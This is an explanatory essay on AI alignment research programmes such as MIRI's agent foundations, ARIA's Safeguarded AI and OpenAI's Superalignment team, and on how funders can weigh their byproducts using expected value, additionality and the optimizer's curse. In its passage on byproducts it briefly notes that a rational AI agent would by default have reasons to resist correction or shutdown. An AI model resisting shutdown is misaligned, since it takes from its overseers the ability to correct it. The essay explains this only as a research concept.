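# What Alignment Moonshots Leave Behind When They Fall Short

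## What an alignment moonshot is and what it can leave behind

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems do what people intend, and keep doing it as the systems become more capable. A chatbot that flatters a user who wanted honest advice is a small failure of alignment. Much of the research concerns a harder case, superintelligence, or AI far more capable than any human. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, asked how people could ensure that AI systems much smarter than humans follow human intent. On its *Research* page, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit founded in 2000, instead describes the aim as solving the technical problems of building and deploying smarter-than-human AI without causing an extinction-level catastrophe. An AI that carried out the wishes of someone bent on mass harm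 would meet OpenAI's wording but fail MIRI's, so "solving alignment" means somewhat different things to different groups.

The best-known alignment technique today is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model toward the answers they prefer. This works as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones. OpenAI argued in 2023 that people will not be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves, and that existing techniques will therefore not scale to superintelligence. Many researchers respond by improving those techniques piece by piece. Others aim for a complete or nearly complete solution and accept that they will probably not reach it.

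### Why some researchers accept long odds

One argument for aiming so high is that testing a model cannot establish that it is safe. David Dalrymple made this argument in *Safeguarded AI* (2024), when he launched a research programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. An evaluation, as he describes it, puts a finite set of questions to a model, samples the answers and estimates how often they are unsafe. If the rate falls below some threshold, the developer releases the model. An unsafe answer proves that a problem exists, but a clean result gives very little confidence about questions outside the set. Users can also build the model into larger programs that call it repeatedly, which multiplies the untested conditions. Red-teaming, in which skilled people try to provoke the worst possible outputs, has the same limitation and takes up human time.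 Dalrymple wanted a bound on the probability of harm that holds across an infinite family of plausible starting conditions. He conceded that most people consider such a guarantee impossible or impracticable, and said this belief was why so little research had gone into it.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal essay by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside neural networks, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. The author argues that if nobody knows why a fix works, nobody will know when it is about to stop working, and that future systems will probably look very different from present ones. The author admits that full understanding "might not even be possible" but thinks the potential benefit justifies the attempt. A commenter under the essay objects that full human understanding is out of reach because AI systems absorb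 more of the world's detail than any human can hold. The same commenter still wants most of this research to continue, partly because it seems likely to give people new ways of acting on models, a benefit that does not depend on reaching full understanding.

Researchers and observers also disagree about how much the failures so far prove. MIRI (2024), in a strategy update, judged it very unlikely that the field would make progress quickly enough. A reader replied that perhaps ten or twenty people had ever developed an original approach to the problem, many of them with similar assumptions, and that conceptual breakthroughs in physics and biology had often come suddenly. On that view, failure by so few people is weak evidence about whether the problem can be solved, though this does not show that the next attempt has good odds.

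### The moonshots

An *alignment moonshot* is a research programme that aims at a complete or near-complete solution to AI alignment and has a low chance of reaching it. *Are Moonshots Giant Leaps of Faith?*, a 2017 article in Issues in Science and Technology on surges in American research budgets, traces the label "moonshot" to the political and technological success of the Apollo programme. People now use it mostly for projects that are likely to fall short.

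Outsiders may consider a programme a moonshot while its founders consider it a reasonable engineering plan, because they estimate its chance of success differently. OpenAI called its 2023 goal "incredibly ambitious" and said success was not guaranteed, but it also said it was optimistic that a concentrated effort could solve the problem.

Five programmes fit the definition well enough to serve as cases. Agent foundations, MIRI's main line of research from 2013, is mathematical work on how an ideal reasoner embedded in the world should form beliefs and make decisions. Safeguarded AI, the £59 million ARIA programme that Dalrymple designed, set out to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that would use mathematical proof to keep other AI systems within agreed limits. OpenAI's Superalignment team gave itself four years to build a trustworthy AI researcher of roughly human ability and then use it to solve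 the rest of the alignment problem, according to the host of the podcast AXRP in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). In ambitious interpretability, several groups are trying to understand fully how neural networks work, a goal that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, compares to a highly precise MRI scan of a model. Whole-brain emulation is the attempt to build a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour through the same internal causes.

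Whole-brain emulation is the least clear example of an alignment moonshot, because most of the motives listed for it in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) are scientific or medical. The report adds that some people expect emulation to lead to AI with an architecture like our own, which might make alignment easier. MIRI's strategy update also mentions a proposal to pursue emulation instead of building a superhuman AI from scratch.

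### Partial payoffs, byproducts and spillovers

A programme that misses its goal can still produce something valuable, but arguments about that value quickly go wrong when one word is used to mean several things.

A *partial payoff* is value that a programme delivers toward its own goal without reaching it. In ambitious interpretability, for example, researchers look for circuits, the parts of a network that carry out one particular behaviour. A circuit published in 2022 for one simple behaviour contained more than two dozen attention heads (components that move information between words), each with 64 channels. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* reports that a newer technique explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison is loose, as the author says, because the newer technique trains new models that are simpler inside,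 while the older work analysed an existing model. The newer technique is still progress toward the field's goal, even though every existing technique scores zero on the strongest tests of understanding that the author can devise.

A *byproduct* is any lasting output of a programme other than its stated goal. One example is MIRI's logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and refines them over time. It does not align any AI system, but it would still exist if MIRI closed.

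A *spillover* is an effect, good or bad, that a programme's byproduct has outside the programme. Dalrymple predicted one in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). ARIA is paying for open-source software that checks proofs about computer code, and Dalrymple expected AI companies to use it to train their models, because a proof has to cover every case and a proof checker is therefore harder to cheat than a set of tests. He called this a "win-win". The training would also make the models better at formal reasoning in general, and it is debatable whether that spillover is good or bad.

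One output can be a byproduct, a partial payoff and a spillover at once. Zanichelli and colleagues report that scientists now have several complete connectomes of the adult fruit fly, which map its neurons and the connections between them. A connectome is a byproduct because it is a dataset. It is also a partial payoff because it brings the emulation of a fly closer. If a biologist with no interest in emulation uses it to study how flies walk, that is a spillover. The value for emulation and the value to the biologist are separate and can be added, but counting the map itself as a third item would count the same value twice.

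A moonshot can leave behind concepts, tools, methods, data, trained people and knowledge of dead ends. One such concept is corrigibility, MIRI's term for an AI cooperating when its makers try to correct it or shut it down, although a rational agent would by default have reasons to resist. Tools include ARIA's proof-checking software, and methods include techniques for finding circuits. Work on data often also produces cheaper ways of collecting more of it. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the cost of mapping one neuron fell from an estimated $16,500 in the first worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae, though these figures don't show how much of the fall is due to people who wanted brain emulation. Trained people take their skills with them when they leave. Knowledge of dead ends is the least visible byproduct, and it saves others from repeating a failed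 approach if somebody writes down what failed and why.

Some byproducts do harm. A method that makes a model easier to direct may also make it more powerful or more profitable, and so speed up the development that worried the researchers. The field's institutional legacy can also be mixed. Safety researchers interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) named, among the field's mistakes, its support for the leading AI companies and the race that resulted. The interviewer warned that the sample was not necessarily representative, and it included nobody from MIRI. A programme can also do harm by training more people than anyone will later employ. According to *Issues in Science and Technology*, after the United States doubled the budget of its National Institutes of Health between 1998 and 2003, funding stalled, the success rate of grant applications fell from 30% to 12%, and many young scientists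 spent years in low-paid temporary posts.

### How a programme ends shapes what is left

A programme *falls short* when it ends, changes its goal or is made unnecessary by outside progress before it reaches its stated aim. How this happens affects which byproducts survive and what anyone can learn from them.

A moonshot may fall short because its idea turns out to be wrong. Clear refutations of alignment moonshots are hard to find, and the nearest case is an insider's judgment. Neel Nanda leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him, Nanda has concluded that the most ambitious version of the field's goal is probably dead. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* disputes this, calling such reports "greatly exaggerated". When researchers abandon an idea on its merits, they leave behind the knowledge that it doesn't work, and others can judge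 the methods they developed by how well they do more modest jobs. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, which summarises his team's change of direction, Nanda (2025) points to a case at Anthropic in which a simple way of steering a model's internal activity worked better than more complex methods.

A moonshot can also end because its funding stops. OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received that allocation. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, about ten months into the four-year plan, and folded its work into other research, according to a Bloomberg report that Fortune (2024) relayed. We learn very little about the idea from an ending like this, because nobody gave it the trial its proponents had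 asked for. Researchers also leave when a project ends this way. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who led the team, resigned that month, and in August Fortune (2024) listed eight more departures from OpenAI, including the researchers Collin Burns and Jeffrey Wu and the co-founder John Schulman.

Sometimes the leaders change the goal while they still have money. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) expected to hold about $16 million in reserves, enough for just over two years. It had moved its main effort from alignment research to policy and public communication because it thought the research, its own included, had gone "far too slowly". The organisation, its concepts and its papers survive, but few people are still employed to develop the research. Mostly experience carries over to the new work. In a dissenting note to MIRI's strategy update, a staff member argued for keeping a substantial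 focus on research and for using the agent foundations work to build theory that could help regulators. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a less drastic change, in which a team stayed in its field but gave up the aim of reverse-engineering whole networks.

Outside progress can also overtake the work. ARIA had set aside £18 million for a nonprofit to develop the machine-learning half of the gatekeeper. In November 2025 Dalrymple explained that he had cancelled the competition close to the deadline because he now expected many of the same capabilities "to come online soon by default" from the big AI companies. In the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann moved the £18 million into the proof-checking tools. She also gave a non-technical reason for the new direction, that an international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers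 had become less likely. On its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA adds that events had falsified one of its founding hypotheses, that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Such progress lowers the value of anything that competes with the new systems and can raise the value of anything they can use, which is why ARIA dropped its plan to train specialised models and kept the tools.

These endings overlap. ARIA's programme changed its goal because outside progress had overtaken part of it, and MIRI's leaders turned to policy after losing confidence in a line of research they had begun in 2017.

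### Two questions about the remains

A funder deciding whether to back a programme that will probably fail needs to judge how much its byproducts should count. Even for ordinary science, according to *Are Moonshots Giant Leaps of Faith?*, this requires a careful picture of the world without the programme, a measure of the difference between that world and ours, and evidence that the research caused the difference. The paper adds that spillovers from a single project are very hard to measure because they spread so widely. For alignment moonshots, the funder must also count the harmful byproducts and compare the useful ones with what the same money could have bought directly.

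Claims about a programme's byproducts can be hard to trust, because the people who know the byproducts best are usually those who ran the programme, and they have reasons to find them valuable. A claim first made after the goal has been missed may be just as true as an earlier one, but it is harder to tell apart from an excuse. Dalrymple made his claim early, writing in 2024, while the programme was still taking shape, that success in any one of its three planned demonstrations would make it valuable. When OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, it said in a footnote that it hoped the findings would at least help others to plan if the team could not reach high confidence in a solution.

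## Putting byproducts into an expected-value estimate

A funder can value a programme that will probably fail by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. The sum is the programme's expected value. For an alignment moonshot it needs a term for success, a term for the byproducts that remain after a failure, and a deduction for harm:

expected value = p × V + (1 − p) × (a₁B₁ + a₂B₂ + …) − H

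In this formula, p is the chance of success and V is what success would be worth. B₁, B₂ and so on are the gross values of the byproducts, such as a proof checker or a group of trained researchers. Each a is the additionality of one byproduct, the share of its value that would not have existed, or would have come later, without the programme. H is the net harm. The total helps a funder decide only when compared with the best other use of the same money.

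V already includes any tools and trained people that a successful programme produces, so byproducts get their own term only if the programme fails. V also needs a discount if somebody else might solve the problem anyway, and the figures below assume that the funder has already applied it.

The formula applies additionality to each byproduct separately because the byproduct with the largest gross value may not add the most. Suppose a failed programme leaves software worth 3 units, trained people worth 1.5 and a new concept worth 0.5. If 10% of the software's value is additional, 50% of the people's and 90% of the concept's, the additional values are 0.3, 0.75 and 0.45. The software makes up 60% of the gross total but only 20% of the additional total of 1.5 units.

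In practice a funder has to guess at these percentages. Mohsin (2026), in *Estimating the U.S. Government's Return-on-Investment on Scientific Research & Development*, a research agenda from the Federation of American Scientists, writes that evaluators rarely, if ever, establish with enough rigour what would have happened without the funding. She also argues that the usual measures, such as patents and publications, understate what public research produces. So a funder can underestimate the gross value while overestimating the additionality.

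### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a moonshot has a 2% chance of success, and success would be worth 100 units. If it fails, its byproducts are worth 5 units gross, of which 30% is additional. The moonshot does 0.5 units of net harm whether or not it succeeds. The same money would pay for an ordinary research project worth 3.5 units.

Counting the byproducts in full and ignoring the harm gives the moonshot 0.02 × 100 = 2 units from success and 0.98 × 5 = 4.9 units from byproducts. The total, 6.9, is about twice the value of the ordinary project. Counting only the 30% of byproduct value that is additional reduces the 4.9 to 1.47. Subtracting 0.5 for the harm then leaves 2 + 1.47 − 0.5 = 2.97, less than the ordinary project's 3.5. To match it, the moonshot would need 2 units from byproducts, which means an additionality of about 41%.

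The table varies the chance of success and keeps everything else the same.

| Chance of success | Value of success minus harm | Total at 30% additionality | Additionality needed to match the ordinary project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.5 | 1.0 | 80% |
| 1% | 0.5 | 2.0 | 61% |
| 2% | 1.5 | 3.0 | 41% |
| 3% | 2.5 | 4.0 | 21% |
| 4% | 3.5 | 4.9 | 0% |

If the chance of success is 4%, the moonshot matches the ordinary project even without counting its byproducts. Below 4%, the comparison depends on the byproducts. Two people who agree about every byproduct but put the chance of success at 1% and 3% will make opposite recommendations at 30% additionality. It is hard to see how anyone could reliably tell 1% from 3% for a problem that nobody has solved.

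The top row also applies to the stronger claim that a programme was worth funding even though it failed. Once failure is certain, the success term is zero, so the value of the byproducts alone must at least equal the harm plus the value of the ordinary project. That requires 80% additionality, about twice what the same programme needed when it still had a 2% chance of success.

Harm matters less in this example, but only because it is small. Removing it raises the total to 3.47, still just short of 3.5. Doubling it to 1 unit raises the required additionality from 41% to 51%.

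The value of success can outweigh everything else. Someone who takes MIRI's aim of avoiding extinction literally might set V at 1,000 instead of 100. The success term is then 20 units, and 1.47 units of byproducts hardly affect the decision. Byproducts decide the matter only if the success term is roughly equal to the value of an ordinary project.

### Three errors that favour the moonshot

The easiest mistake to make by accident is counting a byproduct twice, once as progress toward the goal and again as a separate benefit. Suppose that, of the 1.5 additional units in the example, 1 unit comes from a method that might help a later programme reach the original goal. A funder who lists "progress toward alignment, 1 unit" and also includes the method among the byproducts will count 2.5 units after a failure instead of 1.5. The moonshot's total then rises from 2.97 to 3.95, which puts it ahead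 of the ordinary project even though the moonshot hasn't changed. As with the fruit-fly connectome, the funder can avoid this by listing effects instead of outputs.

Another error is to count spillovers for the moonshot but not for the projects it is compared with. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on how insurers might regulate AI developers, notes that economists consistently find more spillovers from intangible assets, such as algorithms, than from other kinds. Most AI safety research is intangible, so an ordinary safety project should have spillovers too. If the 3.5 units in the example cover only the ordinary project's own goal, and the project also leaves 1 unit of byproducts, the moonshot has to reach 4.5 units. The additionality it needs then rises from 41% to 61%.

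Exploratory work may still have more spillovers than routine work. The same paper suggests that spillovers and high upfront costs may leave exploratory safety research undersupplied, because whoever pays for it can't capture most of the benefit. That is a reason for public or charitable funders to support exploratory research, but it applies to modest projects as well as moonshots. To claim extra credit for a moonshot, a defender has to show that its spillovers are larger than those of modest exploratory projects.

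The remaining error is to measure a byproduct's general usefulness when the funder's goal is lower AI risk. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the Large Hadron Collider to 2025 and beyond* (2015) measures general usefulness, because it estimates the social value of CERN's particle accelerator. It counts the benefits of ROOT, a free data-analysis program written for the collider, which had about 25,000 users outside physics, mostly in finance. It also values the training of young researchers by the extra salary they earn over their careers. Both are reasonable measures of the benefit to society. For a funder who wants safer AI, though, the finance users add roughly no value, and a researcher who leaves an alignment programme for a highly paid job building more powerful models may count as a loss.

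This correction alone can decide the comparison in the example. If only 2 of the 5 gross units lower AI risk, the moonshot's total falls to about 2.1. Even if those 2 units were entirely additional, the total would be only 3.46, still below the alternative's.

### Buying the byproduct directly

Additionality concerns what would have happened without the programme. A funder also needs to ask whether spending the same money directly on the byproduct would have bought more of it, which is the direct-purchase test. A proof checker from a moonshot may be fully additional, because nobody else was going to write one, and still be a poor return if a team of engineers could have written it for a tenth of the budget.

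The collider analysis priced software in a similar way. It valued ROOT at what users would otherwise have paid for an equivalent commercial product, and GEANT4, which simulates how particles pass through matter, at the cost of developing a comparable tool. For a funder choosing between a moonshot and a direct purchase, the moonshot's software saves no more than the substitute would have cost, however many people use it.

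In the worked example, suppose the funder could spend the moonshot's budget directly on tools and training and get 4 units of them. That becomes the best other use of the money, so the moonshot has to beat 4 instead of 3.5. The funder should compare 4 with the moonshot's whole value of 2.97, which includes the chance of success as well as the byproducts. Comparing it with the byproducts alone would be unfair, unless the defender claims that the byproducts alone justified the programme.

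The test works well for software, data and training, which a funder can describe in advance and order. ARIA did something like this when it moved its machine-learning money into proof-checking tools. The test works badly for concepts, since a funder can't commission an idea no one has had yet. If a moonshot's most valuable byproduct is a surprise, buying byproducts directly would have missed it. But a funder can't know beforehand that this will happen, and ordinary research also produces surprises.

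*Forecasting the Socio-Economic Impact of the Large Hadron Collider* (2016) prices the collider's byproducts one by one, dividing the benefits among scientists, students and young researchers, firms that supply the machine or learn from it, and the general public. It then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with different plausible values for the uncertain inputs. It finds a probability of around 90% that the benefits exceed the costs, with an expected surplus of about €2.9 billion. The calculation sets the value of a possible hit, meaning any practical application of the physics discoveries, at zero because nobody can predict such applications.

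CERN's *Future Circular Collider Feasibility Study Report* (2025) makes the same kind of estimate for a proposed successor. It puts the core benefits of the machine's first stage, including papers, training and open software, at about 24 billion Swiss francs. That is about 4 billion more than the costs, a benefit-cost ratio of roughly 1.2, so the surplus would disappear if the benefits turned out one-sixth lower.

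The choice of method can change an estimate by far more than a sixth. *Early-Career Researchers' Perspective on Future Colliders* (2024) gives two valuations of the future collider, 28.6 billion francs when analysts add up measurable benefits and 570 billion when they survey the public on what it is worth. The people making the estimates can also have a stake in the result. *Socio-economic impacts of the lepton collider-based research infrastructure* (2025), a companion report, was written partly by CERN staff.

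None of these figures passes the direct-purchase test by itself. Benefits that exceed costs show that society gets its money back, but not that spending the same billions on training physicists and writing software without a collider would have returned less. Alignment moonshots are also harder to value than colliders, because CERN can be fairly sure that a collider will be built and will train people, whereas a research programme on an unsolved problem may change direction after a year.

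*Measuring Research Benefits*, a 2017 exchange in Issues in Science and Technology, covers large surges in research funding. In it, a professor of public policy concluded that no method measures research benefits in a fully satisfying way at any level, and he thought funders would have to keep relying on informed expert judgment, with all its biases. Another respondent complained that the article under discussion ignored the negative effects of science, which corresponds to leaving H out of the formula.

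### A funder's estimate of MIRI's research

One such judgment comes from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that said in 2016 it was open to supporting work with a more than 90% chance of failing. In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led its work on technical AI safety, published his assessment of "highly reliable agent design", part of MIRI's agent foundations programme. This work aimed for a complete account of how an AI should reason, on the theory that people who lack that understanding will make serious mistakes in building an AI.

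Dewey agreed with much of that theory, including that the existing formal models of reasoning were unsatisfactory and that some plausible design mistakes would be catastrophic. But he doubted whether the work would apply to real systems. He had found no case of anyone using a complete set of axioms for an AI system to fix or design around a problem in it. He also thought a very promising line of research would have won more support from AI researchers. Open Philanthropy had asked outside computer scientists to review five of MIRI's papers, and the reviews were mostly unfavourable on this point, although some found individual papers novel and impressive.

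Because of these two doubts, he had about 20% credence that the work would significantly help people build aligned AI if it reached a high level of maturity while relatively little other alignment research took place. When he took other research into account, he lowered his credence to about 10%, which he called the figure relevant to the decision. Training AI systems to reason from human examples and feedback looked more promising to him, and if it succeeded, MIRI's approach would have little left to add. He did not go much lower than 10% because several people he respected, at MIRI and elsewhere, were far more optimistic than he was.

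Neither figure can go straight into the formula as p, because both apply only if the research matures. If the chance of that were one in five, 10% would become 2%, the same as in the worked example. Both figures also leave out field-building, the growth in the number of people who know both machine learning and the risks of advanced AI.

Dewey considered field-building and other benefits at the end, after assessing the promise of the research, when he turned to how much money it should get. He expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's spending on technical AI safety to come from field-building. That counted against MIRI's work, which had attracted little interest among AI researchers and so was less likely to draw them into the field. But other funders and researchers were more likely to neglect it, so Open Philanthropy's support would make more difference. MIRI could also use more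 money at once, whereas most other safety research needed a lot of the funder's staff time as well as money.

Dewey concluded that somebody should support enough of this research to keep learning whether it applied to advanced AI, and to give other researchers the chance to come across it and be persuaded. He thought MIRI was already about the right size for that, and was ambivalent about paying for it to grow.

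This is a fairer treatment of spillovers than most. Dewey also counted the byproducts of rival projects, which made the moonshot look worse by comparison. He took neglect by others as a reason to think the funding was additional, and applied this to the research as a whole, including its chance of success. He also counted the value of learning whether the approach works, which is a byproduct even if it doesn't. His numbers are still one person's judgment. He expected some of them to prove mistaken, and the colleagues and MIRI staff who commented on his draft disagreed with him and with one another. MIRI's reply defended the research as basic theory, comparing it to the ideas of Bayes and Shannon, which are used in AI well beyond the problems they first addressed. If the comparison held, the spillovers would be enormous, but Dewey argued that the signs of it were missing.

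### When spillovers help the case for long shots

Open Philanthropy was willing to back likely failures because of a theory that Holden Karnofsky, one of its leaders, called hits-based giving. In his example, one million-dollar grant is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths, and another has a 90% chance of accomplishing nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Both have an expected value of 500 deaths prevented, and Karnofsky saw no reason to prefer the safe one. He suspected that a few enormous successes account for most of the good that philanthropy does, much as a few companies produce most of the returns in venture capital. As evidence, he cited the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research, commonly credited with setting off the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's funding of early work on the contraceptive pill.

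Those examples are all successes, so they are weak evidence of how many similar grants failed. Karnofsky acknowledged this in a footnote, but answered that he had not searched a huge field for his cases, since the philanthropists involved would probably have appeared on any short list of prominent donors to their causes. His answer has some force, but it doesn't establish how often such bets succeed.

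The hits-based argument makes almost no use of byproducts. In Karnofsky's example a failed grant accomplishes nothing, and the expected value of 500 deaths prevented still justifies the grant. If each failure left behind byproducts that prevented 50 deaths, the expected value would rise by 9%, to 545. In the worked example, byproducts supply about half of the final total. So byproducts matter most when the expected value of success is modest, which is when the hits-based argument for a long shot is weakest. Someone who first defends a moonshot by the huge value of success and then falls back on its useful tools has switched arguments, and the moonshot should then be compared with other ways to produce such tools.

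Karnofsky did include safeguards that correspond to other terms in the formula. He recommended considering the worst plausible case as well as the best, and hesitating over any project that would suit another funder. The grant might only speed up work that would have happened anyway, or it might fund something the other funder had rejected for good reasons.

Even with these safeguards, someone who picks the project with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than estimated. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that this happens even if every estimate is unbiased. In a simple illustration, they take three options that are all truly worth zero and give each estimate a random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The option with the highest error ranks first, and on average its estimate is 0.85 too high.

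The further apart the options' true values are, the smaller the expected disappointment. It is 0.54 when the values are 1 unit apart and 0.07 when they are 3 units apart. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to their paper, which had given 0.22 for the 1-unit gap because of a mistake in the simulation.

The curse is worse for long shots, because estimates of their value contain larger errors. The blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), simulated a charity evaluator with 30 options, half of them well studied and half speculative. The true values of both kinds had the same average and spread, but the errors in the speculative estimates were four times as large. Over ten thousand runs, a speculative option came top 93% of the time, and most of those choices were wrong. An evaluator who ignored the speculative options saved nearly twice as many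 lives as one who considered all 30.

The remedy that Smith and Winkler proposed is to pull each estimate back toward a prior, a reasonable guess made before looking at the details of the project:

adjusted value = α × estimate + (1 − α) × prior, where α = 1 / (1 + (spread of errors ÷ spread of true values)²)

In titotal's simulation, the errors in the estimates for well-studied options have half the spread of the true values, so α is 0.8. The errors for speculative options have twice the spread, so α is 0.2. With a prior of zero, a speculative option's estimate must be four times as high as a well-studied option's for their adjusted values to be equal.

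If those weights applied to the worked example, the moonshot would lose even on the enthusiast's figure. Its 6.9 would shrink to about 1.4, while the ordinary project's 3.5 would shrink only to 2.8. But the weights depend on how widely true values vary relative to errors. If the true values of moonshots vary four times as widely as those of ordinary projects, α is 0.8 for both and the original ranking returns. Karnofsky holds a similar view of philanthropy, that a few projects are enormously better than the rest. As titotal notes, extreme true values weaken the curse, while extreme errors strengthen it. We can't yet tell which is more common among alignment moonshots, because no programme has succeeded and shown how valuable a success would be.

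Evaluators find it hard to correct for the optimizer's curse even with better data. GiveWell, which ranks charities by cost-effectiveness, does not explicitly adjust for it, according to titotal. GiveWell does multiply the measured effect of deworming treatments by 0.13, because the main evidence comes from follow-ups to a single experiment. A guess about what an alignment concept will be worth in ten years rests on much less evidence.

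Byproducts can make the curse worse or better. Each byproduct a funder adds to the estimate has its own error. Independent errors add to the overall uncertainty, so a proposal that lists many speculative byproducts has more ways to look better than it is. This happens even if everyone involved is honest, and people who are fond of a programme tend to remember its benefits.

Byproducts that people can already observe have the opposite effect. If a funder can count a tool's users and has asked them what they would have used instead, the tool's value might be known to within a third, while the success term could easily be ten times too high or too low. A programme that gets much of its value from such tools deserves a smaller correction than one that depends entirely on a 2% chance of success. However, the tool then has to be judged like any other, and a funder can ask an engineer what it would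 cost to build.

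## Would the byproduct have appeared anyway?

An engineer can estimate what a tool would cost to build, but not whether somebody else was about to build it. The worked example assumed that 30% of the byproducts' value was additional. To replace that assumption with an estimate, a funder has to work out what would have happened without the programme.

### Never, later or different

A byproduct is fully additional if nobody else would ever have made it. Defenders can easily claim this, but supporting it is hard because it means ruling out that anyone would have made the byproduct at any point in the future. The most likely candidates are concepts that came from one person's unusual way of looking at a problem.

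More often, somebody else would have made the same thing later, so the programme only makes it available sooner. Or somebody would have made a substitute that did the job differently. Suppose a programme writes a proof checker for code produced by AI systems, and without the programme a software company would have written one for its own products. If the programme's version is worth 10 units to the funder and the company's would have been worth 7, the programme adds 3.

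Evaluators who look for the byproduct elsewhere and don't find it can easily overlook a substitute. *Small Business Innovation Applied to National Needs* (Myers, Lanahan and Johnson, 2025), a paper on US research grants to small firms, recommends that future evaluations examine what gets invented as well as who invents it. That advice suits alignment because AI companies will probably build many tools for inspecting and steering their models anyway, though perhaps not the ones an outside inspector would want.

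### The speed-up calculation

When a byproduct would have come later, a simple calculation gives the value of having it sooner:

value added = total value × months brought forward ÷ months of useful life

Suppose a tool is worth 10 units, spread evenly over 60 months of use. If the programme delivers it 6 months before anyone else would have, the programme adds 1 unit. The other 9 would have come anyway, so the programme's additionality is 10%.

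This assumes that the tool becomes obsolete on the same date no matter who makes it. If it would instead last 60 months from whenever it appeared, an early start would bring the same benefits sooner but add no months of use. A fixed end date seems more realistic for AI tools, because new kinds of model make old tools obsolete.

Fast AI progress shortens a programme's lead on anything AI systems may soon produce unaided. Suppose the nearest rival team is 24 months behind, so the programme adds 4 units. If AI systems will be able to write an equivalent tool in 6 months, that falls to 1, however good the tool is. This is why ARIA cancelled its machine-learning competition. Software is probably the byproduct most exposed to this risk, and officials' trust in an experienced adviser is probably among the least exposed.

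The same progress can raise the value of something that people need within a short window. Suppose AI developers will decide how to check a new kind of system during the next 12 months, and all 10 units of the tool's value depend on influencing that choice. A 6-month lead inside the window is worth 5 units. If the rival tool would arrive after the window closed, the programme's tool adds all 10. But if the tool is ready before the window opens, finishing it even earlier adds nothing.

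A defender who argues that time is short must therefore apply the same timetable to both numbers. In the 12-month example, if AI systems could write the tool after 3 months, the lead would be worth only 2.5 units.

### What the researchers would have done instead

A programme also takes people away from other work, which economists call displacement. Suppose a moonshot's team leaves behind 1.5 additional units of byproducts, and the same people would otherwise have produced 1 unit at another laboratory. If the laboratory can't replace them, the net gain is 0.5. If it hires replacements who do 80% as well, it loses 0.2 and the net gain is 1.3. For a funder worried about AI risk, displacement can be a benefit if the researchers would otherwise have made models more powerful.

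Comparing the moonshot with the best other use of the money accounts for the work its staff would otherwise have done only if the alternative project would have hired the same people. A funder who would otherwise have bought computing time has to subtract that work separately. When the byproduct is trained people, those who joined the programme may also have been heading into the field already.

Funding from one source can also displace funding from another. A government grant may pay for research that a company would have funded itself, or it may help a competitor and so make the company's own research less profitable. Economists call this crowding out and have worked hard to measure it.

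### Measuring spillovers without the programme's own account

Link (1996) writes in *Economic performance measures for evaluating government-sponsored research* that when superiors ask research managers how they know a programme is effective, the managers often dodge the question or tell success stories. Dyevre (2024) gives one such story, about vertical farms that build on NASA's work on growing plants in space, and observes that many people regard such cases as cherry-picked.

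Even an impartial evaluator must account for funders putting money where they expect results. After the leukaemia drug Gleevec succeeded, for instance, public and private funders may both have put more money into the cell biology behind it. A rise in patents after a rise in public funding would then be weak evidence that the public funding caused the new patents. Economists therefore look for windfalls, meaning money that reached one field and not another for reasons unrelated to how promising each field was.

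Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, used the funding rules of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to measure windfalls. Scientific committees rank the grant applications, and institutes devoted to particular diseases fund them in order of rank until the money runs out. Applications just above the cutoff should differ little from those just below it. The economists took the 25 applications on each side and calculated what each research area would have received if half of its applications in that band had succeeded. The windfall was the amount the area actually received minus that sum. In their illustration, two areas each have five applications near the cutoff, each for $2 million, so the expected funding for each area is $5 million. One area wins two grants and the other wins three, giving windfalls of minus $1 million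 and plus $1 million.

They tested whether this was luck. Within the band, an application's rank had no statistically significant relationship with the papers or patents that followed, and windfalls in the previous or following year did not predict an area's current funding.

They then counted all private patents related to each area's research, including patents that cited no NIH work. This total rose by 2.7 patents for every extra $10 million of public funding, or about one patent for every two to three grants. It would not have changed if public money had merely replaced private money. Over half of the resulting patents were in disease areas other than the one that was funded.

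The figure of 2.7 is quite uncertain. Its standard error is about 1.4, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly zero to a little over five patents. A simpler comparison, which adjusts for differences between diseases, sciences and years but does not use the windfalls, gives 3.2 with a standard error below 0.4. This estimate is more precise, but it is less able to rule out that funding went to research that already looked promising. The two estimates roughly agree, which is better evidence than either alone.

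The economists' method of sharing out credit made a larger difference. A patent cites 14 publications on average, and these may come from several research areas. $10 million was associated with about 2.5 more patents when they divided each citing patent among the areas it drew on, and with 18.4 more when they credited every area with the whole patent. If several alignment programmes each claimed the full value of a shared tool, the total would be inflated in the same way.

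Comparing near-identical applicants also works for single firms. Howell compared companies just above and just below the cutoff for US Department of Energy grants. The National Academies' *Technical Appendix to Chapter 5* reports her finding that an additional patent cost between $150,000 and $1.5 million in public money. But comparing winners with losers doesn't show how other firms respond.

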